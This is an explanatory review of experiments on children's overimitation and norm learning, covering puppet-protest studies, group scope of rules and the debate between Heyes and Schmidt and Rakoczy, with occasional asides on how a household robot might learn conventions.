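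When the experimenter asked whether the puppet had played correctly, five-year-olds tended to call the short version wrong and the full version right. Three-year-olds mostly called both correct, even though some had protested. Keupp and colleagues suspect the question was too hard for them, since children that age often do better in action than in words.

The difference in presentation accounted for only about 4% of the variation in protest and didn't reliably affect copying. Children who had heard about ringing bells copied the clock hand step about as faithfully but insisted on it less. Keupp and colleagues compare this to how a fan may enjoy copying a soccer player's dance after scoring without thinking that every scorer must do it. A robot that treated every step children copy as a norm would therefore overestimate how much they think is required. Some children who had heard about ringing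 bells still protested, which Keupp and colleagues suggest may reflect promiscuous normativity.

These results also complicate the evidence from the object with the gap. The clock hand was on a separate box and couldn't have affected the marble, but nearly all the children turned it. Hoehl and colleagues attribute such differences to social pressure. Lyons and colleagues had taught children that extra steps were silly and had left the children alone, whereas in several of the studies that found copying across a gap, an adult stayed in the room or talked as if there was a rule. If this explanation is right, children consider both the mechanism and what people seem to expect, and they are most willing to drop a step when it couldn't work and nobody seems to want it.

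Children are also less likely to copy an unnecessary step when it does harm. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, the step destroyed a valuable item belonging to the experimenter. Hoehl and colleagues report that this reduced copying whether the experimenter had presented the activity as a convention or as a way to get a result. Children criticised the puppet for leaving the step out when it was harmless, but for performing it when it destroyed the item. Automatic copying would not produce this reversal, which looks more like a judgement that the duty not to destroy someone's property outweighs the way a game is played.

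### Do children want to be like the model?

The affiliative account is that children copy to get on with the adult or to show that they are alike. Its best evidence comes from Nielsen and Blank (2011). Two adults opened a box, one with useless steps and one without, and then one of them left. Children performed the useless steps only if the adult who had used them stayed. They had seen both methods work, so they seem to have been adapting to the adult who was present.

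Affiliation has more trouble explaining why children protest when others skip the step. A child who taps the box to please an adult has no reason to object when a puppet doesn't, unless she believes that the adult wants everyone to tap it and that she should make sure they do. Hoehl and colleagues point out that this amounts to treating the step as a norm. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports another result that affiliation doesn't easily explain. Children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally at first, and preferred the prosocial model only once they knew more than one way to do the task.

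In a broader version of the account, Tomasello (2016) argues in *Cultural Learning Redux* that children overimitate to identify and affiliate with others in their cultural group, not just with an individual. This is close to the normative account, because the child would be copying "how we do it". The two accounts still differ, because someone can adopt a local habit to fit in without thinking that outsiders who do otherwise are making a mistake.

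*Children over-imitate adults and peers more than puppets* (Stengelin, Ball and colleagues, 2023) reports that 72 German children aged four to six copied adults and other children slightly more than puppets. The children copied useless actions more often when these touched the reward container, whoever demonstrated them, so the mechanism mattered here too.

Children don't always copy adults more than they copy other children. Hoehl and colleagues describe a study in which five-year-olds copied more useless steps from an adult on video than from a child, and another in which four- to six-year-olds were as likely to copy a child as an adult. The second study used a box that was more obviously a toy, and children may regard each other as authorities on toys. In the first, it made no difference whether the model claimed to know the task. This is surprising because, in a 2011 experiment by Schmidt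 and colleagues, children protested much more after watching an adult who seemed to know the objects. Children may trust visible familiarity more than a claim to expertise, or a model's knowledge may affect what they demand of others more than what they copy.

Agreement among the adults demonstrating a task also matters. Evans et al. (2018) studied four- to six-year-olds who watched groups of adults open a prize box. According to Science News' *Kids are selective imitators, not extreme copycats*, if just one adult in four showed the efficient method, children followed that adult instead of the majority. Evans suspects that when all the adults performed the useless step, children concluded that this was how people do it.

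Overimitation also occurs outside Western preschools. Keupp and colleagues cite work by Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010) that found it in different cultures, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) found that boys copied useless steps more than girls across cultures. These findings don't show that overimitation is equally common in each culture. Rates depend so much on the box, the instructions and who is in the room that a difference between two communities could easily come from how each experiment was run.

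### Goal, means and style

A robot that learns by watching must also decide which parts of a demonstration to keep. None of these experiments involved robots, so what follows is an inference from them. Suppose the woman puts away six cups, turning each so that its handle points to the right, and uses her left hand because her right wrist is sore. Neither action is necessary for her goal of getting the cups onto the shelf, but turning the handles may be how the household does it, while using her left hand is only her style that day.

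A robot that infers the goal and then finds its own quickest route to it would behave like Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees. It would be good at puzzle boxes, but it would leave the handles pointing anywhere, because the convention about their direction doesn't help achieve the goal. A robot that replayed the whole movement would preserve the handles' direction, but it would also copy the effects of the sore wrist.

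Many children in Lyons and colleagues' study did something in between, copying what the experimenter did to an object but improving on how he moved. One useless step was to rotate a basket inside a cage, and for some children the experimenter did it with an awkward handle near the axis. Of those who copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to do it. Copying the effect on the object but not the exact movement would be a sensible first guess for a robot too, and it gives the right answer for the cups. It fails for conventions that consist of the movement itself, such as a bow.

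Knowing the goal in advance can help a learner notice which steps may be conventions. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult moved a toy animal to a house in a particular way. Children who already knew that the animal lived there copied the movement more often than children who didn't, who tended just to put the animal in the house. If the observer already knows where the animal is going, the way it moves is the only new information. A robot that already knows how to put cups away could similarly treat any departure from the easiest method as a possible convention. It could still be misled by someone who used a different method because of a sore wrist, so it would need further evidence, such as whether other people in the house do the same.

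Storing more than one description of the act would also help. In *The rationality of (over-) imitation* (2018), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy propose that children represent an action at several levels of a hierarchy of goals at once. A robot could store both "cups on the shelf" and "cups on the shelf with the handles to the right". If turning a cup would knock over a glass, the robot could fall back on the simpler description, much as children gave up the useless step when it caused the experimenter a loss, and resume turning the handles once the glass was out of the way.

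## How children limit a norm to groups, places and kinds of act

Suppose the newcomer has worked out that cups in this household go on the left-hand shelf with their handles to the right. She still doesn't know whether a weekend guest has to follow this norm, or whether the family does the same in its holiday cottage. A learner who inferred norms as readily as a three-year-old and applied them all to everyone everywhere would often correct people to whom the norms didn't apply.

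Three-year-olds tend not to object when an act that would break a game's rule is done at another table, outside the game, or by a foreigner. How they work out these limits is less clear, partly because the experimenters often revealed them.

### Places and games

Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, used two tables. The same familiar objects had their ordinary use at one table and special functions in a game at the other. Someone then used the objects in the ordinary way at one table or the other, which was a mistake only at the game table. Three-year-olds protested in the language of rules at the game table but not at the ordinary one. Two-year-olds did not reliably distinguish the two tables.

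In the second daxing study, Max had said whether he was going to dax or build. Here, children had only the location to go by. Together, the two studies suggest that three-year-olds can use either a statement or a place to work out which rules are in force.

Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, found the same kind of limit in make-believe. Three-year-olds protested when a character treated an object according to its real function after joining a pretend game, but not when she did so without having joined. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe another experiment by the same researchers, in which a yellow stick counted as a toothbrush in a game at one location and as a carrot in a game at another. Three-year-olds could switch between the two identities, but two-year-olds could not. The test is demanding because the stick looks the same in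 both places and is neither a toothbrush nor a carrot.

In the experiments with two locations, though, children had learned what the objects were for at each one, so they had to remember which rule went with which place without having to guess how widely a rule applied. Someone who has seen one cup put into one cupboard does have to guess. These studies don't show what a three-year-old would assume about a third table in another room.

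### Insiders and outsiders

Children can see a table, but an adult who demonstrates something rarely says whom the norm applies to. *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) tested whether three-year-olds enforce their own group's norms on outsiders. An experimenter told each of 64 children that the two of them and the puppet Max were "Daxos". All three had matching multicoloured bracelets, and they played ball and solved a puzzle together. Half of the children then met Henri, a puppet with a black bracelet and a French accent, who said he came from very far away and was a "Fendi". The experimenter remarked that Henri was not a Daxo.

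The experimenter then raised a finger, announced "We do it like this!" and used a set of objects to play a game or make something. Some children saw a game, such as pushing a block into a gutter with a suction head, and the puppet tilted the board instead. Others saw the experimenter make something, such as a balloon with a flower drawn on it, which the puppet burst with a paperclip. Tilting the board breaches a convention, while bursting the balloon does harm, so Schmidt and colleagues classed it as moral. Each child saw one puppet commit four breaches of the same kind. The table gives the average number of tasks in which children protested, and how many of the 16 children in each group protested at least once.

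| What the puppet did | Max, the insider | Henri, the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Played the game differently | 1.81 of 4 tasks; 13 children | 0.56 of 4 tasks; 6 children |
| Destroyed the experimenter's work | 1.81 of 4 tasks; 11 children | 1.75 of 4 tasks; 11 children |

Before these tasks, the puppet had made two practical mistakes, such as pressing on the lid of a music box instead of turning the crank. Children corrected about half of these mistakes whether the puppet was Max or Henri, so they were not simply afraid of Henri. Dislike doesn't explain their protests either, since they were strictest with the puppet they preferred. When they later chose which puppet should play with a toy dolphin, 14 of the 16 who had watched Max get the games wrong chose Max. He seems to have lost their favour only when he was destructive, since just 7 of the 16 children who had seen this chose him.

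Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds apply moral norms to everyone and game norms only to their own group. The evidence is stronger for the claim about game norms. With 16 children in each group and a wide spread of scores, the results for destruction are compatible with a true difference between Max and Henri of about 1.2 tasks in either direction, nearly as large as the difference found in the games. A test of whether the Max-Henri difference varies between games and destruction, calculated from the published averages and spreads, gives a p-value of roughly 0.09. The pattern is plausible, but one experiment of this size doesn't establish it.

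Other studies of wrongs by and against outsiders have had mixed results. The conference abstract *Children's Third-Party Punishment of Unfairness in Outgroups* cites a 2014 study by Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken in which children punished unfairness by members of another group more harshly than unfairness by members of their own group. Unfairness is closer to destroying a balloon than to tilting a board, so this doesn't contradict the result for games, but it counts against the idea that children ignore group membership whenever a norm is moral.

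Children may have stayed silent about Henri's games because they thought the rule didn't bind him, or because they thought it did but he couldn't be expected to know it. Schmidt and colleagues don't separate these explanations when they describe insiders as people who "presumably know and respect the norm". Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because children in the 2011 experiment corrected Max even though he had been asleep during the demonstration. Still, a child might assume that a Daxo who slept through the demonstration knows how Daxos do things.

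Young children seem less willing to excuse breaches of convention than harm. In a 2016 study by Josephs and others, which Schmidt and Rakoczy summarise, children did not blame someone who did harm under physical constraint. They still criticised someone who broke a convention under constraint, though less than someone who was free to comply. Four-year-olds drew this distinction more clearly than three-year-olds. A direct test would be to teach Henri the game before he plays it. If children then corrected him, they had previously excused him because he did not know the game.

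Henri also differed from Max in his bracelet, his group's name, his accent and how long the child had known him. Any one of these might have been enough to make children treat the two differently. Testing children with a stranger who wears the same bracelet as Max would help to separate the effect of group membership from that of familiarity. The distinction matters in a household, because a new lodger has to follow the house rules and an old friend who visits every week may not have to.

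### What the words already settle

The experimenter with the bracelets largely stated the scope of the norm by saying "We do it like this!" shortly after explaining who "we" were. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, the tea-party study by Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), deliberately varied this kind of wording.

The 104 children first heard that they were part of the group ("We are Duke!", after the university). A woman or a six-year-old girl on a video call then recommended one of the less appealing options, such as a vegetable instead of a doughnut. She phrased the recommendation either as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") or as a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack").

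Children switched to her choice 28% of the time for a norm and about 18% of the time for a preference. The 18% was no higher than chance, so the preference may have had no influence. The norm had some influence, even though nobody said that the child should or must do anything.

The two sentences differ in person ("we" or "I"), time ("always" or "today"), place (tea parties at Duke or a single party) and object (a kind of snack or this snack). The cup example has rows for all of these except time. A single ordinary sentence can therefore specify most of what one silent demonstration leaves open, although the experiment can't show which words the children responded to.

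Li and colleagues used the girl to check that children were not just obeying an adult. The check is imperfect because, as they acknowledge, a six-year-old may have seemed like an authority to children half her age. Children also followed the woman in an average of 1.13 of four trials and the girl in 0.71. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but that is little evidence that the speaker had no effect.

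At the end of the session, a puppet departed from the recommendations, and children protested only 6% of the time. Some of the children who didn't protest had just given up a doughnut themselves because of what "we always" do. Children can evidently follow a norm without enforcing it, so a low rate of protest is weak evidence that a child thinks a norm doesn't apply.

### From a group's habits to its members' duties

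Children also often hear what groups do without any suggestion that it matters. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, with harmless habits such as eating different kinds of berries. Children aged 4 to 13, and adults, then judged characters who conformed or didn't, such as a Hibble who ate the berries more typical of Glerks. Children disapproved of the nonconformists, but older children disapproved less. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, they explained their disapproval of a character who listened to the wrong kind of music for their group with phrases such as "that's not allowed".

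Heyes treats such results as evidence that people confuse what is common with what is required, and she doesn't think they entirely outgrow it. Adults in 30 European countries rated questionable behaviours, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they believed them to be. This is only a correlation, and people may also overestimate how common their own vices are.

In their third study, Roberts and colleagues compared a group's habits with an individual's. Children treated only the group's habits as norms. This is hard to reconcile with the snail shell experiment, where children thought a puppet should do what an adult stranger had done once. It is odd that children would hold a puppet to a stranger's single act but not hold someone to their own regular habit.

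Some of the discrepancy may come from age. The youngest children in the berry studies were four, and disapproval declined with age, so three-year-olds might have objected when an individual changed a habit, too. The measures also differ. Roberts and colleagues asked children to judge characters in a story, whereas the children with the snail shell saw a puppet pick up the same objects and do something else in front of them. Judgments and protests don't always agree at this age. In the marble game with the clock hand, some three-year-olds objected to the short version and then said the puppet had played correctly.

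The kind of act probably matters most, though this is an inference from comparing the studies. If one person always eats red berries, the obvious explanation is that she likes them, and nobody else has to share her taste. Custom becomes a better explanation than individual taste if all Hibbles eat red berries. Taste does not easily explain why someone would push a broken shell forward with a piece of wood, so a child who assumes that deliberate acts have reasons may turn to custom straight away.

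The child with the snail shell may also have taken the adult to represent people in general, since she had seen nobody else use the objects. On this view, both inferences depend on a group, and children don't treat an individual's habit as a norm in the berry story because the story presents it as that individual's own. A fair test would show children of the same age an arbitrary act and an act that reflects personal taste, each performed once by one person.

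### Does a group's rule stop at the group?

Roberts and colleagues suggest that a group's regular behavior "rather automatically" leads children to judge those who depart from it. On a strong reading, children assume from the start that a norm applies only within a group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, argue that learners instead use the examples they see to work out whom a norm applies to.

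In one set of experiments, two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, live on the same island, and about a third of each group wears ribbons. Participants hear that the island has rules. They then see four members of one group, all wearing ribbons, and hear about each one, "This is against the rule." They judge whether wearing a ribbon is also against the rule for a member of the other group, without being told whether it is.

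The size of the group that the four offenders come from matters most. Four in a row from a large majority would be unremarkable even if the rule covered the whole island, but four from a small minority would be a strange coincidence unless the rule covered only that minority. A Bayesian model can quantify this intuition.

The 480 adults in the first study responded as this predicts. They extended the rule to the other group in 28% of judgements when the offenders' group made up 20% of the island, in 39% when it made up 50%, and in 48% when it made up 80%. Both groups behaved alike in every version, so the trend could not have come from a tendency to infer what a group should do from what it usually does.

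The second study, with 120 children, used only the 20% and 80% versions. Seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the proportions as adults did. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whichever group the offenders came from. Partington and colleagues found that both adults and children extended rules to the other group more often than an unbiased statistical learner would.

Five-year-olds therefore seem less discriminating than the three-year-olds who let Henri play as he pleased. But the adult in the older study said "we" and emphasized that Henri was not one of the group, while participants in the newer study learned that "the island" has rules, which suggests that the rules apply to everyone who lives there. The younger children in both studies may have adopted the scope that the adult's words suggested. If so, three-year-olds can respect a limit that someone points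 out to them, but the ability to infer an unstated limit from evidence develops several years later.

The island task was also harder to follow, because children had to notice the proportions of two crowds on a screen and answer questions about ribbons. Children of three and four do use proportions in simpler tasks. Partington and colleagues cite an experiment in which a character picked blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, and children inferred that the character preferred blue flowers.

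### When somebody does otherwise

A dissenter shows a child that there may be more than one way of doing something. Hardecker and colleagues showed children videos of other children dropping balls into coloured tubes. When all three children in the video used the same tube, 78% of the viewers chose it too. When a fourth child used a different tube, only 38% chose the majority's tube, and 48% chose the dissenter's.

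About as many children protested at some point after seeing the group and the dissenter (18 of 60) as after seeing the unanimous group (16 of 60). But seeing the dissenter affected which choices children protested against: they protested more when a puppet chose the majority's tube than when it chose the dissenter's, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

Hardecker and colleagues then looked at what each child had copied, taught the puppets and objected to. After a disagreement, seven children treated the dissenter as right and the majority as wrong, four took the opposite view, and three taught the puppets that both tubes were correct. The other 46 gave too little evidence or contradicted themselves. The groups are too small for the proportions to mean much, but they show that a child who sees a counterexample can keep the rule, replace it with another, or decide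 that either act is allowed.

Surprisingly many children sided with one child against three. The dissenter put three balls in a row into the same tube, and Hardecker and colleagues suggest that this persistence may have looked like expertise. The children chose their own tube only after seeing puppets use all three, which may have weakened the majority's influence. The experimenter had also promised a surprise for the correct colour, so a dissenter could have seemed to have found the answer, whereas in a game with no right answer the same child might have seemed only to have a different preference.

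When the videos showed no majority, only two children who each consistently used a different tube, 83% of the participants copied one or the other, but only eight ever protested. The difference in overall rates was not significant, but it fits the idea that children see two people with different steady habits as having personal preferences, much as they saw the solitary berry eater.

### From the act seen to acts not seen

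A norm covers acts that the learner has never seen. If cups go on the left, then putting one on the right or on the windowsill is wrong, even if nobody has demonstrated that mistake. Two-year-olds seem not to extend norms in this way. In *From imitation to implementation*, they protested only against the act they had seen an adult condemn, whereas three-year-olds also protested against a new act that didn't match the norm. When no adult had demonstrated enforcement, two-year-olds hardly protested at all, while three-year-olds did so quite often.

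The two-year-olds may have learned something closer to "say no when someone does that" than to a standard for how the thing should be done. That would be a much smaller achievement, but either way they would respond the same when someone repeated the act the adult had condemned. An experiment that tests only that act therefore can't show which they learned.

Older children extend what they have seen much further. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged nine to eleven a slideshow about an invented place near Boston called Neighborhood X. Each child saw one of two versions, which had the same actors in the same eleven scenes. In the considerate version, for example, a woman cleaned graffiti off a wall, and in the inconsiderate version she sprayed it on.

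The children then estimated how many people in Neighborhood X would do each of five things. Three of these had not appeared in the slides: recycling, carrying groceries for an elderly neighbour, and keeping a parcel meant for another household. The two groups gave sharply different answers, including on those three, so they had formed a general idea of what people there were like.

This affected how much the children gave away. Each child had 13 quarters to divide with an anonymous child in Neighborhood X. Those who had seen the inconsiderate version gave a median of five, and those who had seen the considerate version gave six. The odds of giving less were about 3.4 times as high in the first group. Both groups had earlier given a median of about six to a child in their own neighbourhood, so the bad examples lowered giving. The good examples didn't raise it, but most of the children were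 already giving away close to half, which left little room for an increase.

The effect of the slides seemed limited to Neighborhood X. At the end, children could help the researchers by encoding words in a cipher for as long as they liked. The number of words they encoded was related to how considerate they thought their own neighbours were, but not to which slides they had seen. This is weaker evidence of a limit by place than it seems, because the task changed along with the setting. Encoding words for an adult is a different act from sharing money with a child, and perhaps the slides would not have affected it in any setting. Having the children divide quarters with a child from a third neighbourhood would have been a cleaner comparison.

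Children may have given smaller gifts for other reasons. The inconsiderate version made them sadder, but Schroeder and colleagues found that mood no longer predicted giving once they accounted for children's beliefs about the neighbourhood. The researchers could not rule out that children wanted to punish a recipient they expected to be nasty, or that they saw the residents as outsiders. Nearly all of the participants were white children from comfortable neighbourhoods that they described as friendly.

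The expectation the children formed from the slides was also descriptive, meaning that it was about what people in Neighborhood X do. Schroeder and colleagues asked them before and after the slideshow how acceptable each of the five behaviours was, and the children's answers did not change. A child could learn that people in Neighborhood X drop litter, and even become a little stingier towards them, without coming to think that littering was acceptable. In the snail shell case, three-year-olds inferred what everyone must do from a single example of what someone did. But the older children already had firm views about litter, whereas the three-year-olds would not have had firm views about snail shells.

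## Whether protest shows an understanding of norms

Most of the evidence on how young children learn norms comes from what they say and do when a puppet acts differently from what they have seen. If a child objects because she thinks the puppet has broken a rule, the experiments show how she learns rules. But she may object only because the puppet did something odd and she wants it to stop. In that case, the experiments show how quickly children get used to a way of doing something, and she may not have inferred a norm.

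### The case that children understand norms

Schmidt and Rakoczy think that children have a basic but solid understanding of norms by the age of two or three. A child who calls the puppet's act wrong, even though it doesn't affect her, is holding a newcomer to a standard, and she does this only while the puppet is playing the game. The review *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* adds that children talk about how "we" do it or how "it is done", which expresses more than their own dislike of the act.

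Children also seem to have some idea where arbitrary rules come from. In a 2016 experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds and several puppets set up a new game rule together. If everyone had agreed to the rule, the children later enforced it against a participant who broke it. If anyone had dissented, they didn't protest, even when 90% of the group had been in favour. Most adults would be less strict, but the result suggests that the children thought a rule needed agreement to be binding.

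In another experiment, which Brandl and colleagues summarise, a character objected without good reason to someone playing a game properly. Three-year-olds defended the player, with remarks such as "Yes, you may play with it". Since they protested against an unjustified objection, they seem to have some idea of what a rule permits as well as what it forbids.

Some researchers go further and argue that people are born with mental mechanisms specifically for norms. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich set out the best-known version in 2006. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes their model as having two innate mechanisms. One picks up signs of a norm in the community and works out what the norm requires. The other stores the rule, motivates the person to follow it, detects violations and motivates punishment. The rules themselves come from the culture. Sripada and Stich point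 out that all societies have norms, that norms are important, and that children follow and enforce them early without needing lessons. People also follow norms for their own sake, for instance by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again.

The snail shell experiment fits this model well, because a mechanism that infers norms automatically would sometimes infer one that doesn't exist. But a child could understand norms at three without having inherited a special mechanism for them. Schmidt and Rakoczy favour an account of this kind, in which toddlers first learn that there is a right way to do their part in an activity with one other person, and later extend this understanding to larger groups and more abstract rules.

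### Heyes's simpler explanation

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes argues that young children can protest without having a concept of a norm. She explains their protests with learning processes that people share with many other animals and use for many things besides norms.

Suppose a child has just watched an adult push the snail shell with the wood. On Heyes's account, the child copies the act because she has just seen it and familiar things are pleasant, and because adults have often rewarded her for copying them. The puppet then does something else. Unexpected events tend to be mildly unpleasant, and the child also doesn't get the approval or warm feeling she expected. She becomes unfriendly towards the puppet and tries to bring back the familiar act. She has learned that saying "No!", "Stop!" and "must" often changes what other people do. Heyes calls these "pushy words",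 and a child can use them without thinking about what anyone ought to do.

In this account, children develop rule-based thinking later. They build it gradually out of reasoning and an understanding of other minds, largely by talking with other people. Heyes therefore accepts that people have special ways of thinking about norms, but she thinks they learn them from their culture, much as they learn to read.

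Her proposed mechanism supports her case better than her point that one act by one person is no evidence of a norm. People often draw conclusions from too little evidence, so that point shows at most that the conclusion about the shell was unjustified.

Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the protests. In both conditions of the first daxing study, children had already seen the experimenter tilt the board, yet they protested much more when tilting was a mistake in the game. In the 2011 experiment, Max's act was equally new to all four groups, but their protests still varied with the adult's manner.

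Heyes can explain these results through reward. She suggests that adults are especially likely to have rewarded children for copying someone who acts without hesitation in full view, as the man who knew the objects did and the one who kept shrugging did not. Adults presumably don't often praise children for copying accidents. In the daxing game, the experimenter's "Oops" alone could have made tilting the board seem bad.

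A history of rewards can explain nearly any pattern after the fact, because nobody recorded what the children's parents had rewarded. The agreement experiment is harder to explain this way, because a single dissenter would have to make a way of playing less familiar or less rewarding even though nine-tenths of the group supported it. Hearing one person say no may be enough to do this, but Heyes would need evidence for that.

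Chimpanzees also learn from rewards and notice unexpected events, but in an experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, they punished a thief only when it had taken their own food, not when it robbed another chimpanzee. This is another difficulty for Heyes's account. Heyes could reply that humans inherit a greater sensitivity to social rewards, and that a child who can talk can object from across a table. Both replies are plausible, but they imply that the processes humans share with other apes are not enough by themselves to explain children's protest.

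A wish to change what someone is doing also only partly explains the children's wording. It fits "Stop!", but "It doesn't go like this" contains no command. Children might have learned that sentence as a set phrase, and in the daxing game the experimenter had just said something very similar. In the later experiment with five puppets, some children used the language of rules to object without having heard such a remark, though not very often.

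### Tests that could separate the two

Heyes proposes experiments to distinguish the two explanations. In one, researchers would make the puppet's act as familiar to the child as the adult's. If protest comes from unfamiliarity, it should decline. In another, they would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. Protest should then reverse, so that children object when the puppet copies the adult. Heyes expects neither change to have much effect if the children are applying rules.

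The first daxing study partly resembles the familiarity test, but the adult told children which act was wrong, so the study can't show what effect familiarity has when no one tells them. Neither the daxing nor the snail shell experiments included anything similar to the reward test.

Neither test would be as decisive as Heyes suggests. A child who sees the other act many times may conclude that both acts are allowed, and a child who earns rewards for opposing an adult may conclude that opposing him is the rule of the game. Either child's protests would then change because she had inferred a different norm. A better test would make the alternative familiar without making it look acceptable, for example by having the adult do it repeatedly by accident. Heyes would predict less protest, but a child who understood that accidents don't set rules should protest as much as before.

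Schmidt and Rakoczy argue more broadly that many accounts in this field are too vague to produce competing predictions. They recommend adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree on a test and then run it together.

### Authority, broken announcements and helping

Brandl and colleagues accept that the children notice that something has gone wrong, but doubt that it has to be the breach of a norm. They suggest that a child may be reacting to disobedience towards the adult, the puppet not doing what he said he would do, or his apparent inability to do it. They classified eleven papers by whether each of these could have contributed to the protests. They ruled out all three in only two papers, both of which concern wrongs to other people and not arbitrary rules. One is about property. In the other, a puppet tore up a drawing that another puppet had made, and more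 three-year-olds protested than when she tore up a blank sheet.

Children may protest because of the experimenter's authority. She introduces the game, so the child may take over her role and enforce her wishes. In Brandl and colleagues' versions of the daxing study, many children first looked at the experimenter and began to intervene only when she ignored them. But children in the 2011 experiment protested as much after overhearing a stranger who gave them no instructions, and the preschoolers who invented their own ways of playing had no adult's method to defend. The tea-party study, *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, also counts against the authority explanation, though it measured conformity rather than enforcement. Children probably give extra weight to what adults do, but obedience can't explain all the protests.

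Max says that he is going to dax and then does something else, so three-year-olds who protest might be correcting his statement rather than his action. Children as young as 16 months correct adults who use the wrong word for a common object. This objection is a particular problem for the second daxing study, because its two conditions differed mainly in what Max had announced.

To separate the two, Brandl and colleagues used a rule that children already knew. Thirty-seven children aged three to five watched an experimenter act out a story with toy figures beside a model road with a traffic light. In the story, a father explained the rules to his children, who left and then came back one at a time, each announcing "I am going to cross the road". One crossed on green and another on red. A third didn't cross, although the light was green, and walked across the yard instead. Every participant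 saw all three endings.

No child objected when the figure crossed on green. Only five children (14%) said anything when it crossed on red, and just one of them used normative language. But 15 children (41%) spoke up when the figure walked across the yard, although it had broken no traffic rule. Six of them used normative language, such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!" Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the children's silence about the red light, since 97% of answers to questions about the rules were correct. The story format doesn't explain it either, since Brandl and colleagues' miniature daxing game drew normative protest about as often as the original.

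This shows that children can use the same sort of language to object to a broken announcement as to a broken rule, but they may not have understood the two events in the same way. Characters in stories often misbehave, and a child may wait to see what happens to one who crosses on red. Walking into the yard after announcing a trip across the road looks more like a mistake by the storyteller, so "But that's not the road!" may have been meant for the experimenter. The father was also standing next to the traffic light, and children may have thought it was his job to tell off his child.

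The silence about the red light also confirms how little a lack of protest reveals, since nearly all of these children knew the rule.

Other experiments answer the objection more directly. The puppet made no conflicting announcement in the 2011 experiment or in the game with two tables, and children still protested selectively. Schmidt and Rakoczy also describe a study in which three-year-olds could tell who was at fault when words and actions disagreed. The children corrected the speaker if he had misdescribed what someone was doing, but the actor if he had failed to follow an instruction. Irritation at a mismatch wouldn't by itself produce this difference. It remains unclear how much of the protest in the original daxing studies came from Max's announcement. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that a child may also think people ought to do what they say, in which case the protest would still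 be about a norm, though a different one.

A child may say "It doesn't go like this" to help a puppet she thinks can't manage the task, especially after a warm-up in which it kept making mistakes. In a study of Turkish two- and three-year-olds by Tunçgenç and others, the puppet either broke the rule freely or had its hands tied and couldn't hold the stick. Children offered more help to the puppet with tied hands, but their normative protest did not decrease, so the same words can evidently accompany both help and criticism.

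Someone who helps must still think there is something to get right. Max did get the block into the gutter, so a child who offers to show him how daxing goes is comparing his method with a standard. But the helping explanation weakens the claim that she blames him or thinks he has a reason to comply. Most of the puppet studies show a sense of correctness more clearly than a sense of obligation.

Brandl and colleagues conclude that protest can be evidence that a child understands norms, but not proof. They suggest looking at what children do before they protest. In their example, a girl named Ronnie has a bedtime of eight. When her mother comes to turn off the light early, Ronnie looks at the clock and perhaps points to it. She would probably complain about the dark at any hour, but checking the clock suggests that she thinks the rule limits what her mother may do. An experiment could use the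 same idea by having the adult who taught a game break its rules, since a child who was only enforcing the adult's wishes would have no reason to object.

### Do objections to a puppet count?

Children know that Max is a toy, so they might only be pretending to tell him off. Rakoczy (2022), in *Puppet studies present clear and distinct windows into the child's mind*, replies that people use their ordinary concepts when they pretend. Someone who sees three carrots on a screen and then a fourth counts them as she would count real carrots, even though she doesn't treat them as real food. Likewise, a child who pretends that Max is a player and tells him that he is playing wrongly is using her real idea of a mistake.

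This is a reasonable answer to the worry that puppet studies show only what children think about puppets. It doesn't answer Heyes's doubt that children have the relevant concept, or show how often they would object to a person rather than a puppet. Rakoczy accepts that pretending is a poor guide to some motives. A child's willingness to touch a toy lion is weak evidence of how she feels about real lions, and adults sometimes gamble differently when the money is real.

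He also warns against concluding much from a lack of protest. Two-year-olds may protest less because they are less comfortable with puppets, or children may think that anything is allowed in a world where stuffed animals talk.

Researchers use puppets because they need a partner who follows a script and isn't an adult authority, and training other children to break rules raises ethical problems. In 2022, Rakoczy mentioned robots as a possible alternative but wrote that sufficiently sensitive ones were not yet available. A later experiment in eight societies showed that real children can sometimes be the partner without acting.

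### Before the third birthday

Protest does not seem to depend on fluent use of words such as "must", since even 18-month-olds show signs of it. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), an adult taught infants a simple action, either stressing that this was how "we" do it or presenting it as her own preference. A puppet then did something different. In two experiments, the infants intervened and corrected the puppet more when the adult had presented the action as how "we" do it.

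The action was the same in both conditions, so its familiarity doesn't easily explain the difference. But in the first condition the adult had drawn the infants into a shared activity, which may have been more rewarding. Schmidt and colleagues interpret the corrections as expressing an expectation about a particular partner, something like "You should do X!", which children later extend to everyone. This is a weaker claim than saying that 18-month-olds understand general norms.

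Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, looked for signs of this understanding at an even younger age. They showed 11-month-olds animated stories in which two characters performed the same action with a pair of objects, such as knocking two balls together. The first character greeted the second warmly. A third character then performed either the same action or a different one, and the other two either welcomed this character with happy sounds or turned away angrily.

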